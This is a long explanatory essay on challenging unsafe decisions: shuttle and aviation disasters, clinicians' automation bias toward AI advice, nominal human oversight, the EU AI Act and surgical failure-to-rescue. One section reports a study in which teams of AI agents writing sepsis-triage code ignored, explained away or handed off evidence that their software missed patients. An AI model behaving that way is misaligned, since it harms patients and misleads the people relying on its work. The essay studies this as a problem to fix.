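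Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminding his superiors that NASA itself told staff, on its posters, to speak up if something was unsafe. He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Other engineers told investigators they had feared ridicule.

Without pictures, the team relied on a computer model meant for much smaller debris; the foam was about 400 times larger than the pieces in its database. The model predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because it usually overestimated damage. They concluded that the strike did not endanger the flight, and Rocha accepted their analysis. Managers could therefore say that the engineers agreed with them, although the engineers had never received the pictures they had asked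 for. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

A photograph alone would not have saved the crew. Ham had said that NASA could do little about damage anyway, and if people believed that, they had no reason to look for it. But nobody can plan a repair or a rescue for damage they do not know about. A chief engineer at NASA could not get a photograph, even though the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier could stop a landing without having to prove anything was wrong.

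### Teaching people to speak and to listen

Airlines responded to accidents like Tenerife with crew resource management, which trains a crew to use what every member knows. Captains still make the final decision, but they practise explaining their plans and asking whether anyone has doubts. Junior pilots practise raising problems early, and everyone learns to check that messages have been understood.

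One technique is graded assertiveness, in which a speaker becomes more direct each time a concern goes unanswered. The KLM engineer might first have said that he had not heard Pan Am report clear of the runway, then that he was worried it was still there. He might next have suggested holding to ask the tower, and finally told the captain to stop. Because the aircraft was already rolling, he would have had to start with one of the later steps.

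Under the two-challenge rule, someone who has clearly challenged a decision twice without getting an adequate answer must act. In a cockpit this can mean taking the controls, and in a hospital it usually means calling someone more senior. The rule helps because a junior who follows it is obeying a procedure rather than defying a superior. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's copilot questioned the descent twice, and with such a rule he might have known what to do next.

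These techniques help people speak up more than they help others listen. Boisjoly and Thompson were already assertive. Lund might have held his position if Mason had asked him for the strongest case against launching. The order of a meeting matters too. On 24 January 2003, Columbia's managers heard that the crew had been assured there were "no concerns" about the strike. They heard the engineers' assessment about 25 minutes later. An engineer who disagreed would then have had to contradict a message that NASA had already sent to the crew.

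Training leaves out what Amy Edmondson calls psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can ask questions, admit errors or disagree without being humiliated or punished. In her surveys, teams that felt safer also reported asking for help and discussing errors more. That fits the theory, but such surveys cannot show which came first, since people may feel safe because their managers acted on earlier warnings.

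*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports observations of 26 nurses in nine hospitals. When supplies were missing or equipment was broken, nurses usually worked around the problem, so the cause remained for the next shift. Tucker and Edmondson attribute this partly to a lack of psychological safety, but also to time pressure and to managers who rewarded individual heroics. A nurse who feels safe raising a problem may still not have time to do so when patients are waiting.

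Fear does not fully explain the shuttle cases either. Some engineers on Columbia's debris team were afraid of ridicule, but Boisjoly stopped arguing because he believed managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer, and Rocha deferred to the chain of command. A friendlier team might not have changed either man's mind about who was entitled to decide.

The sociologist Silbey (2009) argues in *Taming Prometheus* that talk of "safety culture" often puts responsibility on the lowest-ranked workers and hides differences of power and interest. For example, an employer can train every nurse to speak up, leave staffing unchanged, and then ask after an accident why a nurse didn't speak up. Her criticism applies less to programmes that also train senior staff and give juniors real authority.

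### Safety staff who can say no

Some organisations employ people mainly to challenge decisions, but these people can do so only if they do not depend on the managers they are challenging. Vaughan's *System Effects* compares the two shuttle accidents and finds that NASA's internal safety staff relied on the agency for money and authority. Budget cuts reduced their numbers and they could not run their own tests, so they had to judge risks from the analysis of the team that wanted to fly. An outside safety panel was more independent, but it inspected too rarely to catch a problem that the engineers had not already called serious.

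The Challenger commission recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety bodies throughout NASA. The agency created the office, but each space centre's safety staff still reported to that centre's director and were funded by the activities they oversaw. During Columbia's flight, a manager from the headquarters safety office raised the question of getting pictures of the shuttle with two other safety officials. One of them, the highest-ranking safety official in NASA, had no separate information with which to challenge the shuttle's managers and said he would defer to them.

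A useful safety office therefore needs its own budget, access to raw data, the power to order a test or a delay, and people who know the work well. Inspectors who are too far from the engineers will miss problems, while those who sit among them every day may come to share their assumptions. Rotating some staff between inspection and engineering would reduce both risks, as long as nobody has to assess a former manager's project.

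### From better attitudes to fewer accidents

A course can change what people say about speaking up without changing what they do, and a questionnaire afterwards measures only what they say. A much better test of behaviour is to train some junior staff, chosen at random, and then put both trained and untrained juniors in a simulator where an actor playing a senior doctor orders something plainly dangerous. Observers who don't know which juniors were trained record who objects and how clearly. Still, people in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and they don't depend on the actor for a reference.

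Even a real change in behaviour may have little effect on patients. Suppose a hospital's senior doctors make 100 dangerous decisions a year, and juniors notice 60 of them. Before training, juniors speak up about half of those and seniors heed a third of the warnings:

60 × 0.5 × ⅓ = 10 decisions stopped.

After training, juniors speak up 80 per cent of the time:

60 × 0.8 × ⅓ = 16 decisions stopped.

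The training made juniors speak up over 50% more often, but the number of dangerous decisions that went ahead fell only from 90 to 84. In a single hospital, that number could easily change by six from one year to the next by chance. If the hospital had instead left the juniors untrained and persuaded seniors to heed two thirds of the warnings, it would have stopped 20 dangerous decisions.

To detect such an effect, researchers need many hospitals and a comparison group that has not yet had the training. Aviation's record does not provide that comparison, because airlines adopted crew training while aircraft, warning devices and reporting systems were also improving.

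### What challenges cost

Dangerous decisions are usually rare, so even people who are good at spotting them will often challenge safe ones. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 decisions are dangerous, and staff challenge 8 of those and 2 per cent of the other 990. They make about 28 challenges, of which 20 are mistaken. If each challenge takes two minutes to resolve, the organisation stops eight dangerous decisions for less than an hour's work, but if each delays a launch by a day, the delays total four weeks.

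The evidence needed for a challenge should depend on what the challenger is asking for. Columbia's engineers wanted a photograph, which would have interrupted some experiments while the shuttle turned. They should have needed much less evidence than someone asking to end the mission, but NASA made them show that the request was mandatory.

False alarms also tire the people who have to listen to them. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually criticise plans. That would protect useful dissenters, but coworkers soon learn to discount someone who objects to everything. Critics are harder to dismiss if they say what evidence would settle the matter, and they can then be reassured more easily when the worry is groundless.

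An organisation can also invite challenge merely as a formality. NASA's readiness reviews before each launch had four levels, encouraged adversarial questions and were open to all. But reviewers at the upper levels relied on the project team's analysis, so the reviews repeatedly approved flights with damaged O-rings. The question about disagreement at the end of the Challenger teleconference was a similar formality. A chair who wants a real answer could ask each engineer by name before announcing a view.

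### When rules or rank should prevail

When there is too little time for discussion, one person has to decide. If an engine fails during take-off, the captain must immediately choose whether to stop or continue, because a crew that argues may lose the seconds in which either choice would have been safe. Deferring to expertise, as crews do on aircraft carriers, does not remove this need, because two experts may disagree. The crew can question the decision once the aircraft is under control.

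When there is time, a useful default is to take the more cautious option if it is safe and easy to reverse. Delaying Challenger's launch until a warmer day would have been both, and so would holding the KLM aircraft until the tower replied. The default does not help when both options are dangerous, as when a surgeon must either continue a difficult operation or leave it half finished. In such cases, the person in charge should hear the objection and then choose.

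A fixed rule is best when people must act together but cannot talk to each other. In the Überlingen mid-air collision, the collision-avoidance devices could keep the two aircraft apart only if both crews followed them. A pilot who relied on their own judgement, or followed a controller who could not see the devices' instructions, was likely to cancel out the other crew's manoeuvre. A rule that crews must follow the device would have protected them, even though it takes away most of a pilot's freedom to overrule a machine.

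## Challenging what an AI tool says

Unlike a collision-avoidance device, most AI tools in hospitals advise on one patient at a time, and the doctor often has minutes or hours to decide. A hospital that asks her to approve each recommendation relies on her to reject the bad ones. Automation bias makes her less likely to do so, and researchers have measured the size of this effect.

### What a doctor needs in order to say no

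Suppose the heparin tool recommends 1,800 units an hour for a patient who has been on 1,200. The doctor is more likely to catch an error if she has already worked out roughly what she would give, because 1,800 will then surprise her. She also needs to see the weight and blood result the tool used, and to have time to compare them with the patient. If the recommendation is wrong, she must be able to change the rate herself without first persuading the vendor or the head of department.

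A doctor who overrides an AI tool needs to know that nobody will punish her for a reasonable decision that turns out badly, but the law gives her little reassurance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, explains that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if she rejects a right one. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. If managers ask doctors to justify overrides but not acceptances, doctors will usually be safer accepting the tool's recommendation, even when that isn't safer for the patient.

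### Challenge by the person affected

Patients may also want to dispute a tool's output. Alfrink and colleagues developed the idea of "contestable AI" in 2023. It includes challenges by the people a decision affects, and applies throughout a system's life, starting with its design.

A doctor has the record open and can stop a wrong dose before it reaches the patient. Patients and benefit claimants usually learn of a decision after it has taken effect and may not know that software played a part, but they often know the decisive fact. The patient whose AI-drafted note included "no history of bleeding" knew about her ulcer and would probably have corrected the note if the clinic had shown it to her.

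The families in the Dutch benefits scandal needed a chance to correct the record. They also needed an official who had to answer them and could withdraw the accusation. An official who occasionally overrules the software can't replace an appeal, because that official may never hear the family's side.

EU data protection law gives people a right to contest some decisions made solely by automated means. If an official signs every decision without reading it, errors can get through, and the authority can argue that the decisions were not solely automated, which can make them harder to appeal.

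### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions the radiologists wrongly believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

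| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The differences are enormous, but they overstate the harm. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the study compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. Sánchez points out that the supposed system was also wrong far more often than those in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers.

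In a later experiment, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. They also looked less closely at the images of those cancers when they had AI prompts, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026).

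This is direct evidence that human and machine errors are dependent, which makes it unsafe to multiply their miss rates. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that false alarms did much less damage. That makes sense, because a reader can examine a marked spot and decide it is harmless, but an unmarked image gives them no particular spot to check. The study was small, and its images included an unusually high share of AI errors.

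Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the rest got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

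The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those with faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment the difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The average hides how much the errors mattered where they occurred. If they did no harm in the other three cases, the drop in the faulty ones was about

14 ÷ 0.5 = 28 points.

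NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss may have been even larger among those who did. The 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune, but it may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Hospitals that worry about staff deferring to machines should therefore also worry about them deferring to consultants.

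### Experience and time pressure

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study read the mammogram correctly about twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment in which the AI raised false alarms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of those scans as unremarkable without AI and only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable both times.

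That experiment had only nine readers, so the result for each level of experience rests on a few people. But it fits the eye-tracking study, whose readers were also experienced and coped well with false alarms. Long practice seems to help people dismiss the AI's false alarms much more than it helps them catch what the AI has missed.

Time pressure can make a wrong AI suggestion more harmful. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. In 7 per cent of cases, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice from the AI. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but their estimates seemed to worsen more when it happened. Experts with more professional experience and more belief in their own ability relied less on the AI.

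Staff may not be able to tell a manager whether an AI tool is misleading them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had affected their answers, but apparently not whether it had improved them.

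### Which remedies work

In 2023 Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study. Researchers have since tested several such remedies, with mixed results.

Explanations of AI advice have helped people catch its errors less than hoped. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A radiologist can check a marked spot in seconds, but a doctor checking a diagnosis may have to work through the whole case again. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove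 the harm.

An AI tool that cites sources can improve physicians' accuracy overall and still lead them to abandon correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

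These numbers are small, and the physicians were not randomly assigned to see supportive sources. A physician who already has doubts may read a source more generously. Still, the result is some evidence of what Kasneci and Kasneci call "legitimacy laundering", in which documents lend authority to a conclusion they do not justify. It also complicates their recommendation that high-stakes tools should link claims to sources. Links help only if the sources support the claims, and a busy doctor will seldom read enough of a source to check.

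A separate warning about doubtful answers has done better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), from the team behind the Pakistani trial, randomised 72 physicians trained in using AI and again put errors in the recommendations for three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating supplied by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

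That is about half the damage that planted errors did in the earlier trial, although the two used different models and physicians. The overall score covered both sound and faulty recommendations, so the physicians gained more from the signals than they lost. The trial cannot show which part of the display helped. The traffic light is effectively a second opinion, so if all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the physician will see a reassuring green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

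Some designers of AI tools make users think before they can accept an answer. For example, the tool may withhold its recommendation until a doctor has entered her own, or ask her a question about the tool's recommendation. *AI Watchdog* reports that such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, which tested three such steps and found no reduction in the influence of biased recommendations.

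Committing to an answer first may also lead to worse decisions when the AI is good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians work with a version of GPT-4. Some saw its analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 85 per cent overall and those who saw it afterwards scored 82, compared with 75 per cent without AI. The trial was too small to detect a difference of three points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the analysis, so their trial provides little evidence on whether committing first protects against wrong advice.

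When the physician went first in this study, the software received her answers before it produced its own. Its list then contained all three of her diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. Answering first protected the physician's independence, but it apparently let her answers influence the AI's. A better design would run the AI's analysis without the physician's answers and hide the results until she had entered them.

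The wording of a question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, but users thought them more helpful. Asking both kinds was no improvement. Reviewing a draft differs from prescribing heparin, but a hospital should be wary of choosing between kinds of question by asking staff which they prefer.

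A forced pause gives people time but no instructions for using it. A doctor can spend a ten-second pause just waiting for the "accept" button to light up. It would probably be better to ask her to enter the patient's latest weight during that time.

### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore correct advice from AI tools, and this can be more common than following wrong advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians started with a wrong answer and saw a correct one from the AI 171 times, and they failed to adopt it 61 times. They gave up a correct answer after wrong advice 17 times.

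Something similar may explain a puzzling result from a trial that Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians scored 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers proposed that physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or had asked poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

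A remedy for over-reliance can also make doctors reject more correct advice. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A stern warning raises the share of wrong recommendations that doctors reject from 50 to 80 per cent, so they stop 15 more errors. It also raises the share of correct recommendations they reject from 2 to 6 per cent, so they reject 38 more of the 950 correct ones. The warning is worthwhile if the errors are overdoses and the rejected correct recommendations are minor adjustments, but not if both matter equally. A study that tests doctors only on deliberately wrong recommendations cannot detect this loss.

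### Oversight in name only

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally reviews the AI's output but cannot in practice judge it independently. A pharmacist who must approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Her name will appear on all 400 approvals, so after an accident the hospital can show that a qualified person approved the dose.

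They propose detecting this by measuring how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override the tool, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. The first two measurements are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The pharmacist has not read a ten-page record if she approves it in four seconds, but if she takes five minutes, she may have read it carefully or been interrupted.

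Override rates are even easier to misread. Suppose doctors override 20 of a tool's 1,000 recommendations, or 2 per cent. All of these situations would produce that figure:

| Wrong recommendations | Overrides that were justified | Errors that got through | Good recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 19 |

The doctors in the first row are perfect, and those in the second would do better to accept all the tool's output. The doctors in the third row are right every time they object, but four fifths of the errors still reach patients. A manager who sees only the 2 per cent cannot tell these hospitals apart. Knowing the tool's error rate would rule out some of the possibilities, but it would not distinguish the first two rows, which have the same error rate.

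An error rate of about 2 per cent is realistic for some tools. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of AI-assisted pathology, the AI's displayed answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3 per cent. In 12 of those 120, the pathologist was less accurate because they adopted the wrong answer. This rate of harm is much lower than one might expect from the experiments with planted errors, though it excludes mistakes that pathologists would have made anyway.

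A high override rate is ambiguous too. Sánchez describes an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 88 per cent of its alerts were false, so doctors who dismissed most of them were right to. But the model also missed two thirds of sepsis cases. No override rate would have revealed those misses, because doctors can only override alerts that appear.

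Planted errors give a much clearer answer because the hospital knows which recommendations are wrong. Suppose it plants 50 and doctors catch 20. Their catch rate is 40 per cent, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 54 per cent. The hospital can also include recommendations that a panel has confirmed as right, to see how often doctors reject good advice. If *e* is the tool's real error rate, *h* the share of errors doctors catch and *f* the share of good recommendations they reject, then

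override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

With an override rate of 2 per cent, *h* at 40 per cent and *f* at 0.5 per cent,

*e* = (0.02 − 0.005) ÷ (0.4 − 0.005) ≈ 0.038.

In 1,000 recommendations, the tool makes about 38 errors. Doctors stop 15 of them and let 23 through, and they also reject about five good recommendations. The override rate is informative here only because the hospital measured the other two quantities separately.

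The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. An obvious error, such as a dose a hundred times too high, would make reviewers look better than they are. The hospital must also prevent planted errors from reaching patients, for example by having the software withdraw each one as soon as the doctor clicks "accept". Staff should know that the tests happen, but not when. If managers discipline people who miss a planted error, staff will warn each other when a test is under way, and managers will learn less about how well the review works.

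When the catch rate is low, retraining the reviewers may not help. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a minimum review time for critical decisions, access to the original evidence, a named person responsible for the whole system's safety, and thresholds at which the organisation must stop using the system. A hospital that cannot spare more than 72 seconds per recommendation could have the pharmacist properly review only the riskiest 50, but it would then have to admit that nobody is checking the other 350.

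### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

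These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them, along with the other rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for most AI medical devices.

The Act covers much of what the doctor with the heparin tool needs, particularly authority and an understanding of the tool. It does not set a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, and it does not protect her from discipline if she overrides the tool and is wrong. Sánchez objects that a person can satisfy a requirement for a "human in the loop" by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. The Act requires more than a signature, because oversight must be effective. But a regulator who never asks hospitals for the results of tests with planted errors will find it hard to prove that a hospital's oversight is ineffective.

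### When AI agents have to challenge each other

AI agents now often work in teams, where they could catch each other's errors. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had a safety goal, to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and a business goal, to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient.

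Nobody could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Even software that treated exactly those 27 would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

a patient. The agents had to choose how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

A single agent did the whole job, while in each team a manager agent divided it among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Testing a team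 on one task is therefore not enough to tell how it will behave on another.

On the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average across the models. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data and discover that it was missing patients. When they did, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. The gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. This does not prove that those behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign them at random. The behaviours also explained much less of the gap on the news task.

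Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap either. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Naming one coder safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked better, though unevenly. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with written safety requirements, which the manager agent gave to every coder.

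A coder agent that stays within its assigned task may be behaving as it should, because developers want agents to respect limits. An agent that rewrote other agents' work whenever it disagreed would create new hazards. The safety lead role solves this by giving one agent both the duty to check the work as a whole and permission to change it. Columbia's engineers similarly needed someone who could order a photograph.

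All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so a reviewer may have missed the same errors as the agent it reviewed. Reviewers built on a different company's model might catch more errors, but Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude.

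## How operators recover after an error

Some errors take effect because nobody challenged them or because the challenge came too late. People can often still prevent or limit the loss if they detect that something is wrong, diagnose it, stabilise the situation and correct the fault.

*On error management* (Helmreich, 2000) describes an ear operation on a healthy eight-year-old boy in which the team missed several chances to recover from errors. The anaesthetist did not listen to the boy's chest after inserting a breathing tube, and left two monitoring devices unconnected. Surgery began at 8:20. About half an hour later the carbon dioxide readings began to rise, and the anaesthetist stopped writing them on the chart. Nurses saw him nodding in his chair but were afraid of a confrontation. At 10:15 the surgeon realised that the tube had become disconnected, and the anaesthetist reconnected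 it without checking the boy's breathing. At 10:30 the surgeon told him that the boy was taking 60 breaths a minute, but the anaesthetist did nothing. The boy's heart stopped at 11:02.

An emergency team then found that mucus had half blocked the tube and that a heater had melted the plastic tubing of the breathing circuit. They replaced the tube and switched off the heater, but the boy died. Both faults were easy to correct, but more than two hours had passed since the first warning sign. Several people had detected that something was wrong, but nobody worked out what it was until the emergency team came.

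Operators can sometimes recover from an error before they diagnose it. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) advises pilots to "recover first, analyse the causes later". In its example, a crew enters the approach to runway 26R instead of 26L in the flight computer, and the aircraft starts towards the wrong runway. The pilots could search the computer for the mistake, but disconnecting the autopilot and flying to 26L by hand is quicker.

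This works because flying by hand is safe whatever the computer has got wrong. A doctor whose patient's blood pressure drops after surgery may have no response that is safe whatever the cause. Extra fluid helps if the patient is bleeding but can do harm if the heart is failing, so the doctor needs at least a rough diagnosis first.

### Fewer errors or better recovery

The arithmetic for errors that staff fail to catch also applies to errors they fail to recover from:

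harm rate = error rate × share not recovered.

A hospital that makes 20 serious errors in every 1,000 operations and fails to recover from a fifth of them harms 4 patients. A hospital that makes only 10 such errors but fails to recover from half of them is less safe, because it harms 5. If the second hospital cut its errors to 6 and still failed to recover from half, it would harm 3 and be the safer of the two.

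Surgery is a good field for testing which factor matters more, because researchers can count complications and deaths separately. Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick did so in 2009 for 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery in American hospitals. They ranked the hospitals by death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and divided them into five groups. The first two rows below give the figures for the groups with the lowest and highest death rates, and the third row is the product of the first two.

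| | Highest-mortality hospitals | Lowest-mortality hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a major complication | 18.2% | 16.2% |
| Deaths among those patients | 21.4% | 12.5% |
| Deaths after a major complication, as a share of all patients | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| All deaths | 6.9% | 3.5% |

Doctors call a death after a complication a failure to rescue. If the worst hospitals had cut their complications to the best hospitals' rate, these deaths would have fallen by about 0.4 percentage points. If they had instead matched the best hospitals at keeping patients with complications alive, the deaths would have fallen by 1.6 points.

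The result supports the idea that recovery can separate safe organisations from dangerous ones, with two qualifications. First, a complication can occur without an error, as when a wound becomes infected after a faultless operation. Second, the formula leaves many deaths unexplained. In the worst hospitals, deaths after major complications make up only 3.9 of the 6.9 percentage points in the overall death rate, and most of the other deaths were presumably among patients with no major complication on record. This split is approximate because the overall death rates are risk-adjusted.

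Differences between the hospitals' patients could also produce a gap like this. NEJM Clinician notes that the high- and low-mortality hospitals did similar mixes of procedures, which makes this explanation less likely, but their patients could still differ in frailty and in other ways that records capture badly.

Ranking hospitals by deaths probably exaggerates the gap as well. A hospital where several patients with complications happened to die is more likely to land in the worst group, and its rescue rate will look poor even if its care is average. Chance distorts the complication rate less, because complications are more common than deaths and the ranking wasn't based on them.

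Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping hospitals by how many operations they do. *In-hospital mortality and failure to rescue following hepatobiliary surgery in Germany* took this approach to operations on the liver and bile ducts. Complication rates hardly differed between the groups, but in the busiest hospitals 21 per cent of patients who had a complication after a major operation died, compared with 29 per cent in the least busy.

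*Volume-Outcome Relationship in Surgical and Cardiac Transcatheter Interventions* reviews a study of almost 120,000 Medicare patients who had heart or aortic surgery. The number of operations a hospital did was more closely related to failure to rescue than to complications. But for two of the three types of operation, the least busy hospitals also had significantly more complications.

Hospitals still differ in how often patients die after a complication. Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026), in *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, analysed five years of Swiss records covering 41,506 patients. After adjustment for measured risks, the odds of death were 3.1 times as high in the worst hospital as in the best, a gap unlikely to be due to chance alone. If one in ten patients with a complication died in the best hospital, about one in four would die in the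 worst.

Better rescue can save many lives only where most deaths follow a complication. That was the case in *Failure to rescue patients after emergency laparotomy for large bowel perforation*, in which 857 of 1,029 deaths, or 83 per cent, came after a recorded complication. The figures in *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality*, a Japanese study of injured patients, are very different. There 12.7 per cent of patients had a complication and 10.2 per cent of those died, which accounts for

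0.127 × 0.102 ≈ 1.3 per cent

of all patients, or about a third of the 3.7 per cent who died. The other two thirds had no recorded complication from which anyone could have rescued them.

### Recovery on the operating table

Hospital records show that some teams recover better than others, but not what they do differently. Marc de Leval, a heart surgeon, worked with James Reason and others to find out by watching operations. *Human factors and cardiac surgery* (de Leval, 2000) analysed 243 arterial switch operations by 21 British surgeons. The operation treats babies born with the heart's two main arteries attached to the wrong chambers. The surgeon swaps these arteries and also moves the coronary arteries, which are only millimetres wide.

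Trained observers watched 173 of the operations, from the anaesthetic to the handover in intensive care. They classed a problem as major if it was potentially life-threatening and as minor if it was unlikely to do serious harm by itself. Major problems were closely related to death, even after adjustment for the babies' condition. But when the team recognised and compensated for a major problem, the risk of death fell sharply.

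By contrast, compensating for minor problems made no measurable difference, and the baby was more likely to die or nearly die the more of them there were. Many were events the staff regarded as normal, such as a colleague interrupting the surgeon with a question. The teams could not recover from problems they had not noticed, and questionnaires asking staff to assess themselves were unhelpful. Preventing these small, frequent problems looks more promising than recovering from them.

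The evidence on compensation is weaker than its statistical significance suggests. Only about 16 of the 243 babies (6.6 per cent) died. Usually a single observer watched each operation, so nobody could check whether a second observer would have classed the problems in the same way. An observer who sees a baby leave the theatre in good condition may also be more likely to conclude that the team compensated well.

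Bhat (2016), in *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery*, reviews a later study of 102 heart operations on children, in which teams compensated for 90 per cent of major problems. With an average of 1.2 major problems in each operation, that leaves

1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12

uncompensated, or about one in every eight operations. Most of the compensation was a reaction to trouble that had already arisen, and better procedures might have prevented some of it.

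The arterial switch has since become safer. *Outcomes of the arterial switch for transposition during infancy* reports an early death rate of 2.6 per cent at one centre since 2000. The death rate alone does not show whether surgical teams now have fewer problems or handle them better.

### What happens on ordinary flights

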